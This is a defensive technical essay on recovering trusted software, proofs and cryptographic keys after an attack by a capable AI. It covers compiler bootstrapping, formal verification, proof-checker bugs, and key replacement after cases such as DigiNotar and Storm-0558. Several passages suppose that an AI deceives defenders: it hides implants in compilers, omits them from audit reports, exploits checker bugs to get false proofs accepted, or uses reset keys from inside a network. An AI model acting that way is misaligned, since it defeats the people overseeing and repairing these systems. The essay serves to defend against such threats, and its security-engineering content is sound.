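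Different hardware and a different operating system protect against implants outside c_T. The two compilations can run on an old processor and still produce code for a new one. But if an AI could attack every current product, neither new hardware nor different authors would be enough.

As with chips, age is the best protection because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Defenders need evidence that a disc is as old as it seems, such as matching copies from several archives that had no contact with one another. A human attacker could still have tampered with the disc long ago, but would have had to anticipate the source code of a compiler that might not yet have existed.

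Old compilers often can't handle new source code. Even a compiler of similar age may fail. Wheeler tried three later versions of GCC that Intel's compiler could not easily compile. Defenders could instead work forward through the versions. Go 1.4 is written in C, so they could compile it with an old C compiler, use it to compile Go 1.5, and continue to the current version, as research!rsc explains. They could also write a new trusted compiler (c_T), which needs to compile only one program and can be very slow without causing a problem, or start with no compiler at all.

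Defenders can rename variables and reorder statements in s_P before compiling it with c_T, which makes an implant less likely to recognize its target. This should work best on a computer with no network connection. There, an implant small enough to hide in a compiler would have to rely on patterns the AI had prepared in advance, because it could neither contain a capable AI model nor contact one.

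### Flaws in the source

A match shows that the machine code does what the source specifies. If someone has written an implant into s_A, then c_A and stage2 will both contain it and the test will pass. Reproducible builds have the same limitation. Someone still has to review the source, which is much easier than reviewing machine code.

Reviewing only a compiler's latest source can miss an implant. Suppose an attacker adds Thompson's code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the implant could persist even though the source of versions 1 and 3 is clean. Defenders can avoid this by testing every release with an independent compiler before using that release to compile anything else.

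Reviewers can also miss hostile code that is in front of them. Programmers have held contests to write C code that looks innocent but does something malicious. Some entries used misleading layout, which software can correct before anyone reads the code, and others imitated common typing mistakes. A capable AI could probably write flaws that are subtler than the contestants' and look like ordinary bugs.

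Defenders can build a working compiler from source that predates the last clean date, then review each later change, including security fixes, before adding it. They have to do this review on a machine they already trust, because a suspect machine could hide hostile changes from them.

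## Rebuilding all software from a few hundred bytes

Defenders who distrust every existing compiler can write a tiny program directly in machine code, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Since 2023, volunteers have built complete operating systems this way.

### What software distributions start from

A Linux distribution combines an operating system with thousands of other programs. Its developers compile these from source, but to begin they need a compiler, a shell (the program that runs typed commands and scripts) and other basic tools. They normally take binaries of these tools from an earlier release, whose developers did the same.

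The binary seed is the machine code that builders must accept without compiling it from source. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from the Guix distribution's manual, puts the usual seed at about 250 MB and describes auditing it as "next to impossible".

A bootstrappable build starts from a very small binary seed and compiles every later tool from source. It uses no old compiler that could insert an implant like Thompson's into the new tools, but people still have to read a lot of source code.

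### A program that a person can check

The first program in most of these chains is hex0. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments and writes one byte for each pair of digits. The digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A (10) to F (15). live-bootstrap's *parts.rst*, which documents one of the main bootstrapping projects, gives this line as an example:

`83EB 02 ; sub_ebx, !2 # --options`

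A person can translate and check it with a pencil and a processor manual:

1. Ignore everything from the semicolon on. This leaves 83, EB and 02.
2. Convert each pair to a number. 83 is 8 × 16 + 3 = 131, EB is 14 × 16 + 11 = 235, and 02 is 2. These three bytes are all that hex0 writes.
3. Look up their meaning. On an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, 83 announces arithmetic with a small constant. EB in binary is 11 101 011, where 11 means that the other number is in a register, 101 means subtraction and 011 means the register EBX. The constant is 02.

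The processor will subtract 2 from EBX, as described in the comment. Step 2 checks that the binary matches the text, and step 3 would reveal a false comment.

Some bytes are labels for the operating system. Debian's *hex0.hex0* begins with 7F 45 4C 46, which marks the file as a Linux program. The last three of these bytes are the character codes for "ELF", the name of the file format.

Guix's version of hex0 is 357 bytes long. Jeremiah Orians created stage0, the project that supplies hex0 and the next few tools. *Re: Using hex programs* (Orians, 2021) estimates that verifying the seed binaries by hand takes about two days, entering them with switches takes two hours, and rebuilding them from the text with two standard tools takes ten seconds. Orians encourages these checks because "I could be an evil genius who tampered with the binaries". An attacker has less reason to target Orians if users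 would discover tampering almost immediately.

A compromised computer could give a false result for the ten-second check. But the check is so simple that almost any machine can do it, including one built from 1970s logic chips, so defenders can run it on several unrelated machines and compare the results.

### From hex0 to a modern compiler

Writing in hex0 is tedious because the programmer has to count the length of every jump. For example, `74 14` makes the processor skip 20 bytes (14 in hexadecimal) if two values are equal. If the programmer inserts a three-byte instruction among the skipped bytes, they must change 14 to 17. The next tools do this counting. A programmer can write the same jump as `0F84 %b` in hex1, where b is a one-letter label, as `74 !loop_options_done` in hex2, and as `je %loop_options_done` in M0.

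This is the main chain, leaving out some small utilities. The sizes for hex0 and the Mes interpreter come from the projects, and the others are rough orders of magnitude.

| Tool | Language of its source | What it adds | Source to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal | Turns digits into bytes | 357 bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | One-letter labels | Hundreds of lines |
| hex2 | hex1 | Labels of any length | Hundreds of lines |
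| M0 | hex2 | Names for instructions | Hundreds of lines |
| cc_x86 | M0 | A small part of the C language | Thousands of lines |
| M2-Planet | C | More of C, and output for six types of processor | Thousands of lines |
| GNU Mes | C and Scheme | A Scheme interpreter and a C compiler that runs on it | 5,000 lines for the interpreter, plus the compiler and libraries |
| tcc | C | Almost all of standard C | Tens of thousands of lines |
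| Old GCC | C | Full C and C++ | Around a million lines or more |
| Modern GCC | C++ | Current languages and processors | Millions of lines |

The builders need old versions of GCC because version 4.8, released in 2013, introduced C++ into GCC's own source, which a C compiler such as tcc can't build. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes building versions 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0 in turn. Other tools also require a series of versions. For example, live-bootstrap builds five successive versions of Perl just to run the programs that prepare later builds.

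Some files look like source code but were generated by another program, and hardly anyone reads them. The live-bootstrap project doesn't accept such files, according to its README. For example, its builders delete one from the bash shell's source and regenerate it. The README credits Guix with the most progress in automating bootstrapping but objects that many Guix packages still use generated files.

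StageX also has each major compiler version rebuild itself, and treats an identical result as evidence that nobody tampered with the compiler. This is weak evidence, because the tampered compiler in Wheeler's Lisp test also reproduced itself. The protection comes instead from the small seed and the readable source.

### What volunteers have built

Guix's developers shrank its seed in stages, from 250 MB to 145 MB in 2019 by removing the compiler and closely related components, then to about 60 MB in 2020 by replacing the shell and basic utilities. In April 2023, Janneke (Jan Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes) announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that more than 22,000 packages were now built starting from the 357-byte program. Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports over 12,500 new packages in the next release.

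live-bootstrap can also do without an existing operating system. It starts with builder-hex0, whose first part fits into the 512 bytes that an older PC loads from disk when it starts. That part compiles a small kernel (the core of an operating system), which had 2,442 lines of commented hexadecimal when live-bootstrap added it in May 2023. The small kernel runs the chain up to tcc. The builders then switch to Fiwix, a simple imitation of an early Linux, and finally to Linux. rick-masters (2023), in *Complete the kernel bootstrap by adding kexec of Linux from Fiwix*, supplied the last link.

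StageX is a distribution of more than 300 packages for building other software. It uses a newer, 181-byte hex0. At least two maintainers build each package on different hardware and sign it only if their hashes match. According to the Zcash Community Forum, a cryptocurrency wallet has moved its builds to StageX.

*A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* (Jansen, 2025) extended live-bootstrap to NixOS, a general-purpose distribution. Three complete offline runs each took 17 to 18 hours on a virtual machine with 12 processor threads and 16 GB of memory. The bootstrap also worked on a ThinkPad T440p, a 2013 laptop, although the last step needed an internet connection. Jansen had to work offline partly because some source files had changed or vanished from their original addresses.

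All of these chains start on x86 processors. The seed is easy to adapt to other processors, and Nieuwenhuizen's patch series *The Full Source Bootstrap* (2022) lists a 526-byte version for 64-bit Arm. The later steps are harder. RISC-V, an open processor design, is newer than the old GCC versions the chain depends on, so Ekaitz Zarraga added support for it to one of them. Zarraga's *Bootstrapping path discovered for RISC-V 64bit* (July 2024) announced a route to GCC 9. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* for June 2026, Zarraga called the work on the old GCC "done" but "probably not great", and another developer had a working draft of the Mes compiler for 64-bit Arm.

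Defenders don't have to wait for these, because a compiler on one type of processor can produce programs for another. Jansen used an x86 machine to make an installer that started on a Raspberry Pi, a small Arm computer.

Volunteers are also trying to simplify the early steps. In a *Show HN* post on Hacker News (2025), a programmer who had reviewed stage0 presented a new C compiler for building tcc. A commenter pointed to pnut, which translates C into readable shell scripts. If two such routes produced identical copies of tcc, an implant in either would be much less likely.

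### Languages with long chains

A bootstrapped C compiler can't directly build the compiler for every other language. Developers increasingly use Rust for security-critical software, and each version of its compiler needs the previous version to build it. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) explains that an independent compiler called mrustc could build Rust 1.54, which left 41 more compilers to build in order to reach 1.95. A newer mrustc can build 1.90, which leaves five. Gentoo, another distribution, already packages mrustc for 1.90.

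mrustc is written in C++, so it connects Rust to the chain from hex0. It can be simpler than an ordinary compiler because it only has to compile one program correctly. ecosyste.ms' *Mutabah's Rust Compiler* describes it as unsuitable for everyday use because of its "terrible error messages". A commenter in Python's *Pre-PEP*, a discussion about using Rust in Python, reports that the official compiler comes out identical whether builders start from mrustc or from the usual binaries. This is a form of diverse double-compiling, so it is convincing only if the C++ compiler behind mrustc is clean.

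StageX builds Rust from source, but Jansen's NixOS still started from a prebuilt Rust compiler. GCC's developers are writing another Rust compiler, but LWN, a Linux news site, reports that part of it currently has to be compiled with the official one. A StageX developer wrote on Hacker News in 2025 that Haskell and Ada had no bootstrap path. Defenders would have to write new compilers for those two languages, accept old binaries or do without the programs that need them.

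### What the builders still assume

The seed does nothing until something loads and runs it. The projects differ in what they use for this:

| Project | Seed | What else the builders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Guix | 357 bytes | A Linux kernel and a 25 MB Guile program |
| StageX | 181 bytes | A Linux kernel and container software |
| live-bootstrap | 512 bytes | Another computer to prepare the disk |
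| Jansen's NixOS | live-bootstrap's 512 bytes and a second seed of 256 | Another computer to prepare the disk, and a ready-made Rust compiler |

All four also rely on the processor and its firmware.

Guix developers write build instructions in the Guile language, and a prebuilt Guile program runs them for the first packages. A tampered copy of that program could change a file between two steps, so Guix's true seed is closer to 25 MB than to 357 bytes. In February 2026, Guix users were still discussing the program as part of the distribution. A hostile Linux kernel could also change files during a Guix or StageX build. live-bootstrap avoids this by building its own kernels.

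A 2024 version of live-bootstrap's README states, "Currently, there is no way to perform the bootstrap without external preparations!" Someone has to use another computer to download the source and write it to a disk. Jansen still had to do this in October 2025. Cascadian's April 2026 talk lists versions of stage0 that run directly on a PC's firmware or on bare hardware. stage0 includes a small program that lets a person type in hexadecimal on a machine with no other software. But nobody could type in the source of GCC, so another computer still has to supply it.

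live-bootstrap checks each source archive with a hash program that it has built itself. The list of expected hashes comes from the same disk, however, and a hostile computer could alter both. Defenders could prepare the disk on two unrelated computers and compare the results on an old machine.

Jansen considers malicious firmware a more realistic danger than a tampered disk, because the bootstrap can't prevent it. Defenders would need to clean the firmware first or use a computer stored since before the last clean date. live-bootstrap suits old machines because it needs a start-up method that some newer PCs no longer support.

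The rebuild doesn't yet suit the simplest computers. The README recommends at least 4 GB of memory for a virtual machine, about 250 times as much as Huang's Precursor has. A computer whose chips a person can inspect could run the first few steps and check their hashes, but the large compilers need a modern processor, which defenders have to trust on grounds other than inspection.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

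Bootstrapping shows that each binary comes from its source, but not that the source is free of malicious code. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux distributions include. Jansen recounts that an attacker had added code that could bypass the login check of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely. Nobody noticed the disguised code when it entered the public source. The developer found it only because a login server was behaving strangely.

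A full-source bootstrap would have compiled this implant faithfully, and neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling would have exposed it. Part of the attack appeared only in the release archives that distributions download, not in the project's public repository, so reviewers have to read the exact files that go into the build.

Compression programs are especially sensitive because they unpack the source of everything that follows, and a hostile one could alter the code as it unpacks it. live-bootstrap uses simple unpacking tools that it compiles early in the chain. Until 2020, new versions of some basic GNU programs were available only in the xz format, which Guix's builders couldn't unpack early enough. Two maintainers agreed to publish in an older format as well.

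### Auditing the source

Cascadian reports that Debian has about 37,000 source packages and 380 million lines of code. Reading all of it once would take 950 person-years, assuming a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Finding a flaw disguised as an ordinary mistake could take much longer.

Reading the early chain is a much smaller job. If everything up to tcc comes to 100,000 lines, one person could read it in about three months, and several groups could each do so independently. This is the best place to start because an implant there could reach every later program. Reading five million lines of later compilers and libraries would take 12.5 person-years, which is feasible for a government or a large company.

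Beyond that, defenders have to be selective, for example by leaving out programs they don't need and keeping less important ones away from sensitive data. They can also divide the reading among organizations, each of which signs a statement giving the hashes of the files it has reviewed. *StageX* (Grove and Vick, 2026) mentions decentralized source code review but doesn't explain how it would work.

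AI models could read all 380 million lines far faster than people. Even a suspect model can help find implants, because a person can confirm any flaw it reports. But a report that a file is clean would be weak evidence, because a compromised model could omit the code that the attacker wanted to keep.

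## Software that comes with a proof

An AI's report that a file is clean is weak evidence because it is hard to check. Defenders could instead ask the AI for a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, then check the proof on a machine they trust.

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification. Here is a tiny program that finds the larger of two whole numbers:

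*If a ≥ b, return a. Otherwise, return b.*

Its specification has three parts:

1. The result is at least a.
2. The result is at least b.
3. The result is either a or b.

The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which meets all three requirements. Otherwise b is larger, and the program returns b, which also meets them. These cases cover every possible input, whereas nobody could test every pair of 64-bit numbers.

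If whoever wrote the specification had forgotten part 3, a useless program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would also have met the specification, and its proof would have been valid.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

A formal proof is a series of small steps, each following a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Finding the right steps may take years, but a checker only has to confirm that each one follows a rule, no matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI models are well suited to this work even though they sometimes make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

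After an attack, defenders could therefore use AI models and computers they don't trust. A suspect model could spend weeks in a suspect data center working on a proof that a program meets its specification. Defenders would then copy the program and the proof to an isolated machine and run the checker there. They would need to trust that machine, the checker and the specification, but not the model or the data center. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because defenders can reject any program that arrives without a proof.

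They must also make sure that the verified program is the one in use. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* warns that an attacker could replace a small, trustworthy service with a lookalike. Comparing hashes on a trusted machine would expose the switch.

### Bugs in proof checkers

The checker becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a single bug in it can be serious. If it accepts one contradiction, an attacker can use it to prove anything. Most proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking proofs, reduce this risk by sending every step through a small core called the kernel. Even so, almost all of the major ones have accepted false proofs at some point. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* gives Isabelle as one example.

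Lean, another proof assistant, had two kernel bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a false proof accepted in simpler ways.

The second bug was more worrying. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The old nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated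 bug made it miss the particular error placed there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had adapted the relevant code from the kernel.

Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report. Lean (2026) advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The bug also got past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from dishonest authors.

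*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean accepted because of a bug in a text-splitting function outside Lean's kernel. The bug mattered because Lean lets a proof run a long calculation as a compiled program and accept its answer, which adds the compiler and its supporting code to the trusted computing base. Defenders can reject proofs that use this shortcut, because Lean lists it among a proof's assumptions.

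### Smaller and verified checkers

Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, and its developers proved that its machine code accepts only valid proofs. They checked their proof with another assistant, HOL4, so an attacker could make Candle accept an invalid proof only if the HOL4 proof or its model of the computer was wrong.

Metamath Zero, by Mario Carneiro, uses a proof format simple enough that a short program can check the proofs. That program can check a library of tens of thousands of theorems in under a second. Carneiro aims to use Metamath Zero to prove that its own checker's machine code is correct.

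Checking Lean's proofs takes more work. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that another independent checker took 37 minutes and 6.3 GB of memory to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That is about 400 times as much memory as Huang's Precursor has. Defenders would need a modern computer to check the largest Lean proofs, but they could run different checkers on several unrelated machines.

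### The parts that already have proofs

Researchers have proved important parts of a computer correct, mostly without help from AI:

| Part | What the proof covers | Lowest layer covered | Size and effort | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating system kernel | The kernel follows its specification and enforces limits on what each program may read or change | Machine code on some processors, C on others | 8,700 lines of C, about 200,000 lines of proof, about 11 person-years | Start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code, and devices that write directly to memory |
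| CompCert, a C compiler | Compiled programs do what their C source specifies | Assembly code, a readable form of machine code | About 100,000 lines of code and proof, about six person-years | The assembler, the linker and the compiler used to build CompCert |
| CakeML, a compiler for a language related to OCaml | Compiled programs do what their source specifies, and so does the compiler itself | Machine code | Hundreds of thousands of lines, by an academic team over more than ten years | Code that connects programs to the operating system |
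| HACL*, a cryptography library | Functions give the right answers, stay within their memory and don't choose their steps according to secrets | C | About 7,000 lines of C from 23,000 lines of code and proof in the 2017 release | The tool that produces the C code, and the C compiler |
| Silver, a small processor | The circuit carries out each instruction correctly | Circuit description | A research prototype | The software that configures the chip, and the chip itself |

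seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers proved that the C code follows the specification. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, later extended the proof to machine code, so that "the compiler and linker need not be trusted". If a tampered compiler had added an implant like Thompson's to the kernel, the machine code would no longer match the C code and the proof would fail.

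seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list of assumptions lets reviewers concentrate on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. After an AI attack, the most troubling assumption concerns devices that write directly to memory, since an infected network card could overwrite the kernel. Many processors can restrict which memory each device reaches, but defenders would have to set those restrictions correctly.

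The best practical evidence for CompCert comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In a 2011 study, researchers compiled these programs with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that they found errors in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization stages.

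CompCert doesn't remove the danger of a tampered compiler, however, because an ordinary OCaml compiler turns it into machine code. CakeML's developers avoided this by running their compiler on its own source inside HOL4, one logical step at a time. This produced machine code and a theorem about those exact bytes. HOL4 itself runs on ordinary compiled software, so defenders should repeat the calculation on unrelated computers and compare the results.

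In 2019 the CakeML team connected the compiler to Silver. The combined proof covers everything from a program's source code down to the circuit description, and the team ran the system on an FPGA. Defenders could also randomize the circuit's placement on the FPGA, as described earlier.

### What could be joined today

A Silver machine running programs compiled with CakeML could check hashes or proofs in a locked room. This is the most complete combination available, but the processor is slow and has no ordinary operating system.

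For a more useful computer, defenders could run seL4 on an Arm or RISC-V processor and use HACL* for encryption and signatures. seL4 and HACL* each have a proof, but no single theorem covers the whole system. The two teams used different proof assistants and different mathematical models of C, so one proof may not guarantee exactly what the other assumes.

The largest gaps in verified software are drivers, networking and file systems. Researchers have verified examples of each, including FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it recovers correctly after a crash. In 2021 a team at MIT proved that a network-controlled light switch works correctly, including its driver, compiler and processor. These systems are small, but a general-purpose computer needs drivers for many complicated devices.

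Defenders can work around some of the missing proofs. On seL4, they could run an unverified network driver as a separate program and encrypt and authenticate all data before the driver receives it. If the network device can reach only the driver's memory, a hostile driver could drop or delay messages but could not read them or forge new ones.

### How AI has changed the cost

Verifying seL4 took about two and a half hours of work per line of C, based on Lin's summary of the effort and a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, verifying Debian's 380 million lines would take about 480,000 person-years.

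AI can now write proofs much faster than that. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines, about 65 times as many as seL4's, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the project's platform. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. Anthropic says a team of agents did the work with a general-purpose internal research model and generated about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models write.

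These numbers don't apply directly to software, because AI-written proofs can be very long-winded and mathematical theorems have short, settled statements. But three projects that autumn used the same approach on real programs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such project, which covered 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had tests that fed them random data. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the compiled code would not crash on any input up to 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or 600,000 lines for a typical binary of 18,000 instructions. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

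This is a weaker guarantee than seL4's. A login library that accepted a second, secret password could still pass, because accepting that password wouldn't cause a crash. To rule out such an implant, the specification has to state who may log in.

Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read its earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. To rely on those proofs, people have to trust about 26,000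 lines of specifications and processor model, which one person could read in about 130 hours at 200 lines an hour.

x86 processors are harder to model. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started an AI-assisted project in mid-September and by the end of October had proved how a complete program behaves from start to exit. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives an example of the difficulty. A standard function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in a simple RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version they had to verify. Their theorem assumes one specific processor model and a Linux kernel that behaves as expected. It also allows the program to crash during start-up.

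### Specifications that miss something

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing specifications and choosing models is now the bottleneck. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* describes language models that replace a statement with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. A hostile model could do this deliberately, so people should write or carefully review the specification before the model starts work.

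lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified, shows how much a specification can leave out. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte and states that compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that did nothing in either direction would satisfy this theorem too. Other requirements, such as producing files that other programs can open, need theorems of their own.

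A researcher used Claude to attack lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The tests found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. No theorems covered the part that opens archives, and a 156-byte file could crash it. The other bug was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified." This would also help defenders, who can plan around a specific claim such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" but not around the word "verified," which could refer to almost any property.

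### Hardware and timing

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor matches its model, but real hardware sometimes doesn't. In some memory chips, reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in the next row, a problem called Rowhammer. An attacker could also break the model deliberately with a hardware trojan, so defenders still need to inspect the hardware or compare different chips.

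Many models also leave out how long each step takes. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, so it meets a specification that covers only answers. But an attacker who can measure the time learns how many letters were right, and needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

HACL*'s proofs exclude this kind of leak in the source code, but an ordinary compiler might put it back. The processor can also leak information. Spectre, a group of attacks published in 2018, exploits how processors predict which instructions come next and start running them early. This early execution leaves measurable traces that can reveal secrets, even if the program is correct.

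### A prover that looks for checker bugs

As the false Collatz disproof shows, a hostile AI could get a false proof accepted if it found a bug in each checker that the defenders use. An AI without hostile goals might do the same, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards finding bugs in the checker.

Defenders can make this harder by choosing the checkers after they receive the proof, including at least one the AI has never seen. They can also restrict what a proof may contain. An attacker could reach the Collatz bug only with code that sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal checks. Banning such code would have blocked that attack.

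Old software is very useful against tampered compilers, but an old proof checker can be a liability because it still has every bug found since its release, and the AI may know them all. As with compilers, defenders could start from an old copy and review each published fix before adding it. This is realistic for a small kernel, but much less so for a complete proof assistant.

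## Replacing keys, certificates and identities

A computer with inspected hardware and formally verified software will still install a hostile update that carries the right signature. An attacker who copied the software company's signing key can produce that signature. A website's key lets the attacker impersonate the site, and the key behind an organization's logins lets it log in as any member of staff. Copying a key doesn't change it, so defenders can't tell from the key whether it was copied and have to replace every key the attacker could have read.

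### Chains of certificates and logins

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's address. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. When a browser connects to a bank, it follows a chain of certificates:

1. The bank's server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The browser checks the signature on that certificate with a key from an intermediate certificate.
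3. It checks the intermediate certificate with a key from a root certificate.
4. It accepts the root because the maker of the browser or operating system put it on a built-in list.

Signed programs have a similar chain, with a software developer's certificate in place of the bank's. Authorities keep root keys offline and use intermediate keys for daily work. If someone steals an intermediate key, the authority can revoke it and create another. Someone who steals a root key can keep creating new intermediates until browser and operating system makers remove the root from their lists of trusted roots.

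Logins inside an organization work similarly. Many organizations use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a domain's accounts. When an employee logs in, a central server called a domain controller issues a ticket encrypted with the key of a special account, krbtgt. The employee's computer later presents this ticket to get access to files and mail. For cloud services, another server often issues a login token in SAML format and signs it with a private key.

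### Forged tickets and tokens

In a Golden SAML attack, an attacker who has stolen the login server's token-signing key signs a false token stating, for example, that the finance director has just logged in, and sends it to a cloud service. The cloud service checks only the signature, so changing the director's password or requiring a code from the director's phone doesn't help. Investigators can look for cloud logins that have no matching entry in the login server's records, if the attacker hasn't altered those records. To stop the forgeries, defenders have to replace the signing key and make the cloud service reject the old one.

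Someone with the krbtgt key can forge tickets for the office network in the same way. The SolarWinds clean-up included two resets of this key, because Active Directory also accepts the previous one so that recent tickets still work. The table shows the effect of each reset if the attacker has stolen key K₀:

| Stage | Current key | Previous key | Do tickets forged with K₀ work? |
|---|---|---|---|
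| Before any reset | K₀ | An older key | Yes |
| After the first reset | K₁ | K₀ | Yes |
| After the second reset | K₂ | K₁ | No |

CISA tells agencies to wait for the first reset to finish, which can take a long time on a large network, before starting the second. Otherwise, a domain controller that had not yet received the first new key would share no key with the controllers already using the second.

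In CISA's eviction plan, these resets come before the removal of implants. This order is reasonable against human attackers, because the network is offline and an implant that reads the new key cannot send it to them. But an AI running inside the network could use the new key without outside contact. Defenders who suspect this should rebuild the domain controllers before resetting the key, or reset it twice more after the rebuild.

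Some identities are easy to overlook. CISA tells agencies to check every device registered for a second login step, since the attacker may have added its own. Computers also have passwords for joining the domain, which they normally change every 30 days. CISA shortens this interval to two or three days during the attacker's eviction.

### How long compromised keys stayed valid

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traced the break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to June 17, 2011. The intruder reached the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem.

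DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until someone posted the certificate publicly on August 28. The company revoked it the next evening (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. Staff needed a smartcard to activate each key, but they had left some keys active, so the intruder could use those without copying them. One card reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion, which would have prevented the intruder from using the keys that card activated.

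The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not show that the list was complete, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. The software might also have issued rogue certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

Only browser and operating system makers could remove DigiNotar's roots from their lists of trusted certificates. Mozilla released a version of Firefox without the main root on August 30, six weeks after DigiNotar had detected the break-in, and Apple followed on September 9. DigiNotar went bankrupt, and *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticizes the company for not reporting the attack immediately.

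In 2023 the Chinese espionage group Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open business and government mail too. SC Media reports that the group got into more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organizations. It downloaded 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to The Stack, which also reports that Microsoft had not replaced the key for seven years.

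ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that the group was reading mail by May 15 and that Microsoft began investigating after a customer complained on June 16. Microsoft had dealt with the known techniques by the end of June, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Automation is Key*. The key may have been stolen much earlier, since Duo reports that the operation could have started in 2021. BTW Media points out that customers could not replace Microsoft's key or correct the company's checks.

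In 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices and reached code repositories containing the certificates OpenAI used to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced on May 13 that the company would replace the certificates and gave Mac users until June 12 to update. Revoking the old Mac certificate immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps.

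OpenAI could wait because Mac apps also need notarization, an approval that Apple gives after scanning the app. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would reject a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations and found nothing unexpected. This evidence was stronger than DigiNotar's logs because Apple's records were outside the network that the worm had entered.

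| Case | How long the old key or root stayed accepted | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | About seven weeks after the first rogue certificate, and longer on some devices | Makers of browsers and operating systems |
| Storm-0558 | About six weeks after the known misuse began, and possibly two years after the theft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI | 30 days after the announcement, with new notarizations blocked | OpenAI and Apple |

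An AI that also held Apple's keys could have approved its own fake apps, and the 30-day delay would have been dangerous.

### Generating a new root key

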